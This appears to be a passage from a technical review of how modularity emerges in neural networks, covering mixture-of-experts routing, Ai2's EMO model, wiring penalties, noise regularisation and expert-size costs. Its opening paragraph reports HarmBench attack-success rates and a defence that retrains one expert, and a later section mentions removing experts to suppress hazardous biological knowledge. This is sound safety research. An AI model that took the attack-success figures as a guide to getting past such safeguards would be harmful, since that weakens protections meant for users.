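In a further test, the router sent 94 per cent of prompts from HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, to a single expert. Retraining only that expert on safe responses cut the rate of successful attacks from 0.51 to 0.02, while a score for following instructions changed by only 0.011. Retraining a different expert in the same way had no effect. This is good evidence that one function can be modified separately, but the comparison included only one other ability, instruction following. The result also depends on the router keeping most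 harmful prompts away from the other experts.

The loss figures support a narrower conclusion than their size suggests, because the experts may have specialised more in kinds of prompt than in how to answer them. Four of the seven sources contain only prompts, so the experts trained partly on predicting prompts. When the researchers scored only the responses on unseen datasets, neither the game's mixture nor the learned gate beat the shared adapter.

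Davtyan and colleagues found a similar trade-off using complete networks instead of adapters. They removed central control from their four image networks in two steps, first replacing the central router with one router per network, then letting each network use another's intermediate results. The table gives the score when the best or the worst network handles each image alone.

| Population | Specialisation | Utilisation | Best network | Worst network |
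|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on everything | n/a | n/a | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Central learned router | 0.788 | 0.995 | 0.678 | 0.533 |
| One router per network | 0.926 | 0.846 | 0.672 | 0.546 |
| One router per network, with communication | 0.931 | 0.841 | 0.668 | 0.568 |

Networks still specialise without a shared gate, but a specialist performs much worse than the single general network on images outside its own domains. The networks are also used less evenly than with a shared gate. With one router per network, three networks took two image domains each and the fourth was almost idle. A perfect three-way division of this kind would score 1 on specialisation but 0.79 on utilisation, so the two measures have to be read together.

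Communication recovers part of the performance that specialists lose. In the last version, a network chooses a helper and reads some of the internal values that the helper's attention layers compute for the same image. No gradients pass back to the helper, so it isn't trained to produce values useful to the network reading them. The router that chooses the helper is trained on how much the help reduces the first network's error. For 98 per cent of images, the routers of all the other networks choose the network that performs best alone. A randomly chosen network scored 0.618 by itself. With help it scored 0.653, the same as the single general network. The score fell to 0.380 when the helper's values came from a different image, so the network uses the content of what it reads. Handing the image over entirely worked better than getting help, at 0.662.

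## Using document boundaries to group experts

If a gate sorts words by type, as ModuleFormer's loss allows, a single article needs most of the experts. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues designed EMO, a language model that Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released in May 2026. During training, the gate selects a pool of experts for each document and routes all of the document's tokens to experts in that pool.

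A stricter version of this constraint had worked badly. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, trained small language models with four experts per layer and made each layer's gate send all 1,024 tokens of a sequence to the same two experts. The experts specialised only weakly by topic, and a model trained on Wikipedia in four languages used much the same experts for all four. Perplexity on English web text was 24.98, worse than the 22.63 reached when the gate selected experts for each token separately. A gate frozen at its random starting values did slightly better (24.59) than the learned one, so whatever grouping the gate had learned did not help prediction. EMO is less strict because the tokens of a document share a pool of experts but can use different experts within it.

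### From token probabilities to a pool

In each layer, the gate computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for every token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens. EMO averages them over the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the pool $\mathcal{D}$. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big), \qquad \hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \ \text{ for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

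Each token uses the $k$ experts with the largest $\hat p_t$, and these rescaled values weight the experts' outputs.

Take an invented document with only three tokens, "The enzyme binds", in a layer with four experts, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Choice without a pool | Rescaled weights of experts 1 and 3 | Choice with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
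| The | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 3 |
| enzyme | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.71 and 0.29 | 1 |
| binds | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 3 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.23 | | | |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest averages and form the pool. Without the pool, "The" would have gone to expert 4, which might handle articles in every kind of text. Because the pool excludes expert 4, expert 3 processes the word, receives the gradient and learns a little about "The" in biological writing. After many such documents, a pool should be able to process a whole text, not only its technical terms.

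The drawback is that several pools have to learn the same common words. A shared expert could do some of this learning instead, and Wang and colleagues report that adding one improves performance, but their figures are mixed. In models with shorter training and pools of fixed size, a shared expert raised the full model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 31.9 to 33.6, but lowered the score of every smaller set of experts by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

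The average includes words from later in the document, which aren't available while the model is generating text. Users of the trained model therefore either leave all the experts available or choose a fixed subset in advance.

### Making different documents use different pools

The pool constraint alone doesn't make documents use different pools, since the gate could choose the same one for all of them. Load balancing has to prevent that, and its ability to do so depends on how many documents it covers. The table shows the balancing loss from the second section for two documents and four experts, with each document spread evenly over the experts it uses and the gate's probabilities matching its choices.

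| Experts used | Loss when balancing each document separately | Loss when balancing both together |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents use 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| One document uses 1 and 3, the other 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both documents use all four | 1 | 1 |

With pools of two experts, the arrangement in the last row is impossible. Separate balancing then conflicts with the pool constraint and does not favour different pools over identical ones. Joint balancing favours different pools, and once the documents have them, it no longer conflicts with the constraint. Joint balancing also discourages a division by word type, because experts for articles and prepositions would take up places in every document's pool and leave other experts underused.

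Many training systems compute the balance within a micro-batch, the few documents that one processor handles at a time. Wang and colleagues instead count each expert's tokens across all the processors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already found that experts specialised more when balancing didn't apply to each sequence separately. *Demons in the Detail* (2025), from which EMO takes its method, found that balancing over the whole batch also made experts more specialised, but slowed each training step by 5.8 per cent. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent and barely reduced performance.

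The published evidence for using global balancing in EMO concerns training stability. Micro-batch balancing produced more sudden spikes in the gradients, but Wang and colleagues don't compare how well subsets of experts work under the two methods. The ordinary MoE in their main comparison apparently used global balancing too, so global balancing cannot explain how EMO differs from it.

The other important choice was to draw the pool size at random for each document, anywhere from eight experts to all of them. The next table gives MMLU scores for models trained on 130 billion tokens, after removing some of the experts from each layer.

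| Pool size in training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts works best with 32 available, and making the other 96 available lowers its score by three points. Choosing pool sizes at random removes this problem without lowering the score, even with 32 experts. It also makes the constraint looser than the example above suggests, because the average pool contains about 67 of the 127 experts that the gate can select, and only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer.

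### How the full model and its subsets perform

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about one billion for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and eight are active per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on one trillion tokens, followed by 50 billion in an annealing phase, in which the learning rate falls steadily. They gave an ordinary MoE with the same architecture the same training without pools. These are the scores with all experts available:

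| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the ordinary model, which is slightly generous, because EMO is behind on four of the five rows. It is also behind on those four in a second pair of models with the same design but only 130 billion tokens of training. The constraint therefore probably reduces performance slightly.

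The subset tests grouped the questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro into broad subjects such as law, physics and health, and set aside 40 per cent of each subject's questions for choosing experts. These questions were run through the model, and the experts in each layer were ranked by average gate probability. Only the top experts were kept, and the reduced model was tested on the remaining questions. Averaged over subjects, EMO lost about one point with a quarter of its experts kept and about three with an eighth, while the ordinary model lost about 10 and 15.

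The table gives EMO's scores without further training. The last column is for a model trained normally on the first trillion tokens, with the pool constraint applied only during annealing.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, constraint added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
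| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25, and the full EMO model scores only 17.8 points above that. Keeping 32 experts loses 8 per cent of this margin, keeping 16 loses 16 per cent, and keeping eight loses 38 per cent. If the ordinary model's drops of 10 and 15 points apply to MMLU, they remove 57 and 86 per cent of its margin. It could hardly have lost much more, and Wang and colleagues note in Ai2's announcement that its smallest subsets often score close to chance or below it. The gap between the two models is therefore large in relative terms, but both perform poorly even with all their experts. On GSM8K, EMO solves about one problem in eight, with or without most of its experts. A stronger model might need more of its experts for each subject.

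A more elaborate selection method, Easy-EP, helped the ordinary model when many experts remained, but its scores still fell steeply as the subsets shrank, so poor selection does not explain the model's failure. EMO did well with either method, and one example question with its worked demonstrations was enough to choose a good subset. Scores with random subsets soon fell to chance, so it matters which experts remain.

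EMO's subsets also did at least as well as models of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, except in the catch-all category "other", where the subsets did worse. Wang and colleagues take this exception as evidence that abilities are localised in groups of experts, which is plausible because a mixed set of questions would need experts from many groups. They leave the category out of their averages because it isn't a specific domain. Leaving it out means that the averages describe a favourable use of the model, in which the user knows the subject in advance.

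Adding the constraint late worked better than one might expect. With a quarter of the experts, the model trained this way lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the ordinary model, although only about 5 per cent of its training had used pools. Either the ordinary model already had much of the necessary structure, or 50 billion tokens are enough to reorganise it. Testing subsets of experts at several points during the annealing phase could help to distinguish between these explanations.

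### Topics, and whether a document boundary is a label

To see what the pools had in common, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped these tokens into 32 clusters by their gate probabilities. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote a short description of each cluster. The ordinary model's clusters had descriptions like "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's were described by topics such as health, news reporting, American politics, and film and music. Most tokens of a health article fell into EMO's health cluster, but in the ordinary model they were spread across clusters.

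EMO's training pushes the tokens of a document together, so it is unsurprising that they fall in the same cluster. Separate documents on the same topic also ended up together, which is more informative because nothing in the training marked them as related.

A larger comparison supports this. Wang and colleagues took 20 million web documents in 24 labelled domains, averaged the gate's probabilities within each domain, and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when two domains use the experts in the same proportions. In the ordinary model, most pairs of domains scored above 0.6. In EMO, scores were mostly below 0.4, especially in the later layers, and related domains scored higher than unrelated ones. The early layers of both models distinguished the domains much less, so any modules in EMO probably don't extend through the whole network.

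The domain labels were used only after training, to measure the result. During training, the document boundaries were the only grouping information, and Wang and colleagues call them a "weak supervisory signal". Unlike role labels, they don't assign subjects to particular experts. If all the experts of two pools were swapped, along with the corresponding rows of the gate's matrix, EMO's training loss would be exactly the same, while a loss that ties chemistry texts to expert 5 would change.

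Document boundaries are still information that the trainer chose to use, and using them assumes that whatever stays constant within a document is a good basis for dividing the work. This is often the topic, but it could also be the language, the format or the writer's style, and EMO has no mechanism other than the task loss for selecting among these. The constraint does less to encourage a division by skill, such as arithmetic or logical inference, because a single document may require several skills. The modularity is emergent because nobody specified the groups, although the trainer chose the scale at which they would form.

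### Sufficient groups of experts, but perhaps not separate ones

The subset tests establish sufficiency, the third of the four claims in the first section, which is the right property when the goal is to save memory. Min's invited talk on an earlier version of the method, *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, also defines functional modularity this way, as the independent use of subsets of experts for particular domains.

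Wang and colleagues do not show that the groups are causally separate, because they never remove one subject's experts while keeping the others, in the paper or its appendices. They suggest such removal as a future use, for example to switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a children's product, or to restrict access to biomedical knowledge. This would work only if performance on the removed subject depended on those experts and performance on the other subjects did not.

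Some of the tested subsets must overlap. MMLU has 16 subjects without the "other" category, and 16 separate subsets of 32 experts would require 512 experts, but a layer has only 128. The average expert therefore belongs to four subsets, and deleting the whole chemistry subset would also delete experts that the model uses for other subjects. The subsets could avoid overlap only if they had about eight experts each, and at that size EMO loses more than a third of its margin over chance. Each subject might still have a small core of experts that the model doesn't need for any other subject, but the retention tests can't identify it.

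Some of the overlap may come from the exam format rather than the subjects. Wang and colleagues chose the experts using exam questions preceded by worked examples, in the same format as the test, so each subset probably includes experts that handle exam questions in any subject.

Every subset of experts keeps all the attention layers and the shared expert, so it is sufficient only in combination with them. These components may also hold knowledge of the subject, just as attention did part of the addition in Smithline and Mascioli's toy task. If so, the model could keep some of its chemistry knowledge even after losing every chemistry expert.

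Wang and colleagues tested separate modification in one experiment. They fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model in place of the original experts. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset alone. They give no scores for other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change stayed within one domain.

Results from ordinary models give little reason to assume that EMO would pass a removal test. Salomone and colleagues masked six groups in Command A+, and only one was robustly selective. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed single experts that a model had selected by itself and found no reliable selective drop, possibly because the remaining experts compensated. EMO's routing differs much more between domains, which makes its groups better candidates, but its training never requires the model to perform badly on a document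 without that document's pool. Methods that use labelled data have produced the selective loss that EMO would need to show. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, removed designated experts and cut a score for hazardous biological knowledge by 48.4 points, while MMLU changed by less than three. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, likewise measured both the removed and the retained abilities after switching off modules.

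The same experiment on EMO would need no new training, because Ai2 has released the model and its ordinary counterpart. One could delete the experts that the gate selects more often for chemistry than for other subjects, score all 16 subjects, and repeat this with random groups of the same size and with the ordinary model. Choosing experts by relative use would avoid deleting those used for every exam question. A large drop in chemistry alone would establish separation for that subject, while a small drop everywhere would mean that the remaining experts can compensate for the deleted ones.

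## Pressure from limited wiring, noise and changing tasks

EMO and the competitive objectives create modules by changing which inputs each expert receives. Other researchers instead change the conditions under which the whole network learns. They vary the task during training, penalize connections, add noise to the neurons, or penalize the use of large experts more than small ones. Several of these ideas come from biology, where bodies and brains have distinct parts that nobody designed.

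Most of these methods act on the wiring, so they produce structural modularity directly, but they guarantee functional modularity only when the split between groups of neurons is complete. If no path leads from an input to a group, the group cannot respond to that input, and if no path leads from the group to an output, removing the group cannot harm that output. Even a few connections between the groups remove this guarantee. Béna and Goodman, for example, found networks that had high $Q$ but were barely specialised.

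### Goals that keep changing

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share sub-goals. They tested this on logic circuits and small neural networks, using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population and keeps the members that perform best.

In the neural-network experiment, the input was an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns counted as objects in the left half, and others counted as objects in the right half. One goal was to detect whether both halves contained an object, and the other was to detect whether at least one did. Networks that evolved under a constant goal were not clearly divided into modules. When the goal alternated every few generations, the networks developed one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. In the circuit experiment,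 the goal changed every 20 generations, according to the online essay *Evolution of Modularity*.

Switching can favour this design because the modular network can change goals by changing only the threshold of its final neuron, which one mutation can do. Suppose the two modules output $l$ and $r$, each 1 if its half contains an object and 0 if not, and the final neuron fires when $l + r$ exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 1.5 detects "both" and a threshold of 0.5 detects "at least one". A network that mixes pixels from both halves may need to change many weights at once, so it adapts more slowly after each switch.

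Kashtan and Alon describe the population as moving towards a region of possible networks where good solutions for all the goals lie close together. They add that this region seems to correspond to modular networks. In his doctoral thesis, Kashtan reports that constant goals typically lead to highly optimal systems without modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied the process in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. They note that changing goals can also greatly speed up evolution.

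The weak point is the inference from "close together" to "modular". Switching goals favors networks that need only a small change to meet the new goal, but an entangled network could also need only a small change. A team that began work at the 2022 AI Safety Camp encountered this problem in *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

The team defined a change of goal from loss $L_1$ to loss $L_2$ as modular if two networks exist, one that minimises $L_1$ and one that minimises $L_2$, whose parameters differ only inside a single module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the new goal means searching only a tenth as many dimensions.

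A commenter pointed out that this definition would count almost any change of goal as modular. A large network often needs only a tenth of its parameters for a task, so the solutions to two unrelated goals could use the same tenth in completely different ways while the idle nine tenths stayed identical. The team thought that discarding the idle parameters before the comparison was a promising fix, but left the details open.

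The definition also doesn't imply that evolution would find the modular networks, and in the team's retina experiment it did not. Their networks were non-modular under both alternating and constant goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The team chose parents by a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon and did not repeat the circuit experiment, so this was not an exact replication. Still, an effect that is supposed to explain modularity across biology should appear despite such changes.

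The team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals lets evolution tune an entangled network to that switch. They proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of combinations of the same sub-goals, rarely or never repeating one. They had not ruled out the simpler explanation that their algorithm cannot find modular solutions at all.

There is very little evidence for networks trained by gradient descent. In one informal test, networks learned to predict either $x + y$ or $ax + by$ with changing values of $a$ and $b$. An improvised modularity score moved from about 0.68 to 0.55 over roughly four runs, and the experimenter could not tell whether that was a large change. Alon's group has also looked for causes of modularity other than changing goals. *Mutation-rules and the evolution of Modularity* (2013) examines the nature of the mutations.

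### A price on connections

Modules that help only when the goal changes bring no immediate advantage, so natural selection for them may be weak. A penalty on connections, by contrast, acts all the time. In 2013, Clune and colleagues tested whether such a penalty could explain modularity, using nearly the same retina task. National Geographic describes their network as having eight input neurons in a four-by-two grid and narrowing to a single output neuron.

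Clune and colleagues first evolved networks toward a constant goal. Networks evolved with a connection cost split into separate parts for the left and right halves of the input, while those evolved without one did not divide this way. When the goal then changed once, from "both" to "at least one", the modular networks adapted faster. On this account, connection costs produce modules, which become useful when goals change.

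In this task, a connection from a right-hand pixel to a neuron that detects left-hand patterns adds to the connection cost without helping performance, so removing it improves the network. But if both halves needed the same intermediate result, the connection cost would favour one shared neuron over two separate ones. A connection cost therefore separates only those parts of a task that would benefit little from sharing neurons.

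Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea to gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places the neurons of each layer along a line and stacks the lines. A weight $w$ between neurons at positions $x$ and $x'$ in neighbouring layers adds this amount to the loss:

$$\lambda\,|w|\,\big(A\,|x - x'| + y_*\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $y_*$ is the distance between layers, and $A$ controls how much sideways distance matters. If $A$ is 0, this is the standard $L_1$ penalty, which drives weights towards zero regardless of position. In the experiments with formulas, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1, so a weight between neurons half a unit apart sideways was penalized 11 times as heavily as an equal weight between neurons directly in line.

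Gradient descent can weaken long connections but can't move neurons, so two neurons that ought to be neighbours may be stuck at opposite ends of their layer. To fix this, the method periodically tries swapping the most strongly connected neurons with others in the same layer, and keeps the swaps that most reduce the wiring penalty. Each neuron's weights move with it, so a swap doesn't change the function the network computes.

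In one test, a network was trained to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, $y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$. The trained network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. Because this split runs from the inputs to the outputs, it should be functional as well as structural. Some doubt remains because Liu and colleagues identify modules by eye, from drawings in which very weak connections are invisible.

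For addition modulo 59, by contrast, the wiring formed three parallel trees, and removing one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the tree. Liu and colleagues compare the trees to voters in a majority vote, but two correct voters out of three would still be a majority. It is more likely that each tree supplies part of the evidence and the network needs the sum. In either case, all three trees contribute to a single function, so the network is modular in structure but its modules do not have distinct functions.

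Even adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the wiring between the last hidden layers and the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. Errors on the formulas increased by as much as 11 times but remained small.

Liu and colleagues tried the method only on small problems, including one with a two-layer Transformer, and say its value at larger scale is unclear. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines the method with software that searches for circuits. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning.

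### Noise that grows with activity

A wiring cost treats a weight the same way whether the signal passing through it is strong or weak. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, propose a cost that depends on both the weight and the signal. The firing of real neurons becomes more variable as it becomes stronger, so in their artificial networks a neuron with activation $h$ receives random noise with variance $\sigma^2|h|^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0, every neuron gets equally strong noise. If it is 1, the noise resembles that of many real neurons, whose spikes roughly follow Poisson statistics. If it is 2, the typical size of the noise is proportional to the activation.

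The noise reaches the next layer through the neuron's outgoing weights. The squared error it adds there is, on average, its variance multiplied by the squared weights. Adding this up over the network gives a penalty that has a similar effect without any noise:

$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\big(W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big)^2\,\big|h^{(\ell)}_j\big|^{\alpha}$$

where $W^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer.

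A linear network illustrates when this favours separation. It copies two inputs to two outputs through two hidden neurons. The separate design gives each input its own neuron. The mixed design stores $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in one neuron and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in the other, and the outgoing weights undo the mixing. The table gives the penalty on the outgoing weights for the input (1, 0).

| $\alpha$ | Separate design | Mixed design |
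|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The separate design has a lower penalty than the mixed one only when $\alpha$ is 1. Even then, the mixed design has the lower penalty for the input (1, 1), at 1.41 compared with 2. The experiments were consistent with this: linear networks developed modules when $\alpha$ was 1 and each training example had only one nonzero input, but not when $\alpha$ was 2.

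Nonlinear networks separate more readily. In the main task, each of four outputs is a different random nonlinear function of one of four inputs. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and starts fully connected. Training without noise, or with $\alpha$ at 0, left the inputs mixed. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, four clusters of neurons appeared, one for each function. The penalty alone also produced these clusters, but a standard penalty on squared weights did not.

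Qian and colleagues explain the nonlinear case only approximately, by treating the activation function as a switch on the penalty. Their account predicts that activation functions that level off for large inputs will produce weaker modules, and they found this. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, produces noise whose variance grows with the square of the activation, and it also led to modular wiring.

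The method also worked on a task whose parts were not fully separate. When two of the signals had to be mixed before the functions were applied, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept everything separate after that. When the mixing had to come after the functions, the network mixed them only in its last layer.

The researchers counted clusters from the weights, so their evidence is structural. But each cluster has its own input and output, so the clusters should also be functionally separate, to the extent that the remaining connections between them are negligible. A test with noise supports this. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs have to cancel out, and noise disrupts the cancellation. Networks trained with the new penalty had lower error under noise than networks trained with the standard penalty, but only when there was enough data for clusters to form.

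The amount of data is the main obstacle. To learn that an output ignores an input, the network needs examples close enough together to reveal that changing the input has no effect. If there are $D$ inputs and the range of each has to be cut into $m$ intervals, Qian and colleagues estimate the necessary number of examples as

$$N^* \sim \beta D\,m^D$$

where $\beta$ is a factor above 1 that allows for imprecise estimates. If $m$ is 4, going from four functions to eight multiplies the number by $2 \times 4^4$, or 512. Their experiments also showed exponential growth. A learner that knew which input each output depended on would need only about $m$ examples, however many functions there were.

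Qian and colleagues also report strong generalisation, but for networks that they wired into modules before training with ordinary weight decay. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from training data that covered only the two quadrants where both inputs have the same sign. The modular network was almost as accurate in the other two quadrants, while networks with a fully connected first layer did much worse. In two or three of 20 runs, even the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well. As in Jarvis and colleagues' analysis, the benefit came from module boundaries that the researchers set, so it does not show that networks trained with the penalty would generalise similarly.

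### Penalising links between fixed groups

A trainer can also fix the groups first and discourage connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that simple networks could become easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, cut a layer's inputs and outputs into $k$ blocks of equal size. They define clusterability as the share of the squared weights that lies inside the blocks, and reward it in the loss:

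$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same block}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

Neurons are assigned to blocks arbitrarily, so the assignment doesn't specify their roles. With $k$ blocks, random weights give a clusterability of about $1/k$. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two passes of fine-tuning with four blocks raised clusterability from 0.24 to 0.97. The blocks remain connected even then. There are three times as many weights between blocks as inside them, and at 0.97 a typical weight between blocks is about a ninth as large as one inside a block.

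The best evidence of specialisation comes from a small image classifier with ten classes and four blocks. Golechha and colleagues ran each block alone to test sufficiency, then removed each block in turn to test necessity. One block was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. They plot accuracy for every class after each removal but do not calculate selectivity. The connection penalty that Rossigneux and Haroun used as a baseline similarly made blocks more selective than ordinary training did.

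The penalty also made circuits smaller. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that did not contribute and counted the remaining parameters. Without the penalty, the circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average. Sparsity may explain this more than modularity does, since the penalty concentrates the weights in a quarter of the available places. A comparison with an equally sparse network without blocks would separate the two effects.

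The language-model results are less favourable than they look. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with four blocks and ran each block alone on examples that the intact model got right. The main text describes most examples as needing only one or two blocks, but according to the appendix, this count is the number of blocks that fail when run alone. A count of one, common in the modular model, therefore means each of the other three blocks was enough on its own.

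This is evidence that the blocks are independent but not specialised. If three blocks can each handle an example alone, removing any one of them would probably do little harm. Several blocks may have learned the same skill, or the attention layers may account for most of the model's performance on these examples. The loss does not reward the blocks for being different. The image classifier's blocks may have diverged because each had too little capacity for all ten classes, although Golechha and colleagues did not test this.

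### Experts of unequal size

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) use gated networks with experts of different sizes. Each of the three layers has a recurrent expert with 32 neurons, another with 16, and a skip connection that passes the signal on unchanged. A gate in each layer weights these three components at every time step. The network learns 82 short decision tasks, and its input identifies the current task. A pathway is a combination of experts across the layers.

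Unequal expert sizes alone did not produce stable pathways. Cook and colleagues scored each layer by multiplying each expert's gate weight by the square of its size and adding the results. The squared sizes are 1,024 for the large expert, 256 for the small one and 0 for the skip connection, so a layer that gives them weights of 0.05, 0.34 and 0.61 has a score of about 138. They calculated these scores for every task in 20 separately trained networks and found an average correlation between networks of only 0.03, so a task that used large experts in one network was hardly more likely to do so in another.

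They then added the cost to the loss and scaled it by performance. If $L_i$ is the error on task $i$ and $C_i$ is the average cost of its pathway, the task contributes

$$L_i + \frac{\alpha\,C_i}{L_i + \varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the cost and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. While the error is large, big experts are cheap to use. When the error falls from 1 to 0.1, the cost counts about ten times as much, and training shifts the task towards smaller experts. (The fraction also shrinks if the error grows, so a designer has to prevent it from rewarding mistakes.) The correlation between networks was 0.15 with a plain routing cost and 0.71 with the scaled one.

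These correlations reflect only how much computation each task uses. Two networks could use the same amount for a task but in different layers. Some consistency is also unsurprising, because the loss now links expert size to how hard a task is to learn.

Consistent pathways could not yet work alone. In networks trained without expert dropout, blocking every expert with a gate weight below 0.025 cut accuracy from 98 to about 16 per cent. Cook and colleagues then switched off low-weighted experts at random during training, with a probability that rose from 0 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.8 at a weight of 0. After this training, blocking low-weighted experts reduced accuracy much less, from about 86 per cent to between 74 and 78 per cent (the text and a figure caption differ). But the intact network's accuracy was substantially lower than before, by about 12 percentage points, and the correlation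 between networks fell to 0.51.

The gate came to use more computation for harder tasks. A shorter account, *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), reports a correlation between task difficulty and pathway cost of 0.12 in the original network and 0.62 with the scaled cost, both before the researchers added expert dropout. Removing the large expert from every layer of the final network left the simplest tasks largely intact but severely impaired the hard ones. In the original network, the same removal reduced performance on all tasks almost to chance.

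This is only half of a double dissociation, because Cook and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the small experts instead. Hard tasks might suffer more from any damage. The experts also seem to divide tasks by how much processing each task needs. A large expert that takes part in every difficult task is a shared resource, so removing it could not eliminate one skill while sparing other equally difficult ones.

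### What the pressures assume about the task

Each pressure produces modularity only when the task has a particular kind of structure and no non-modular solution satisfies the pressure equally well. When these conditions aren't met, each pressure fails in a different way.

| Pressure | What the task must offer | How it fails | Largest networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goals (Kashtan and Alon) | Goals that recombine the same sub-goals | Evolution may tune an entangled network to one particular switch | Logic circuits and tiny evolved networks |
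| Connection cost (Clune and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | Parts that need to exchange little information | Separate wiring may serve a single function | Small networks only |
| Penalty on weights and activations (Qian and colleagues) | Outputs that depend on different inputs, and plentiful data | The number of examples needed grows exponentially | Small networks only |
| Penalty on links between blocks (Golechha and colleagues) | Work that suits a preset number of blocks | Blocks may become independent but interchangeable | GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, by fine-tuning |
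| Unequal experts with a usage cost (Cook and colleagues) | Tasks of different difficulty, with their identity in the input | Experts may divide the work by difficulty and not by content | Small networks only |

Ordinary text meets these conditions poorly. Text about chemistry and text about law pass through the same inputs and outputs. A penalty on connections could lead a network to use one mechanism for the language the two subjects share. The network would also need enormous amounts of data to learn by trial and error which of thousands of signals are irrelevant to each other.

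Applying the block penalty to the input weights of the experts in a mixture would restrict each expert to part of the hidden state, which routing objectives do not do. This would bring the experts closer to Fodor's condition of encapsulation. Golechha and colleagues applied their penalty to the corresponding weights of ordinary feed-forward layers, so the change is technically simple. The penalty would probably need a routing objective alongside it to give the experts different inputs, because in GPT-2 small the penalty alone left the blocks able to do much of the same work.

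## Adding partial role labels through gradients or data

A trainer who can label some of the data can choose which part of the network learns from the labeled examples, whereas penalties on wiring don't specify which block learns what. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) showed in *Gradient Routing* how to do this by changing only the backward pass. Later studies extended the method to larger models and measured how many labels it needs.

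### A mask on the backward pass

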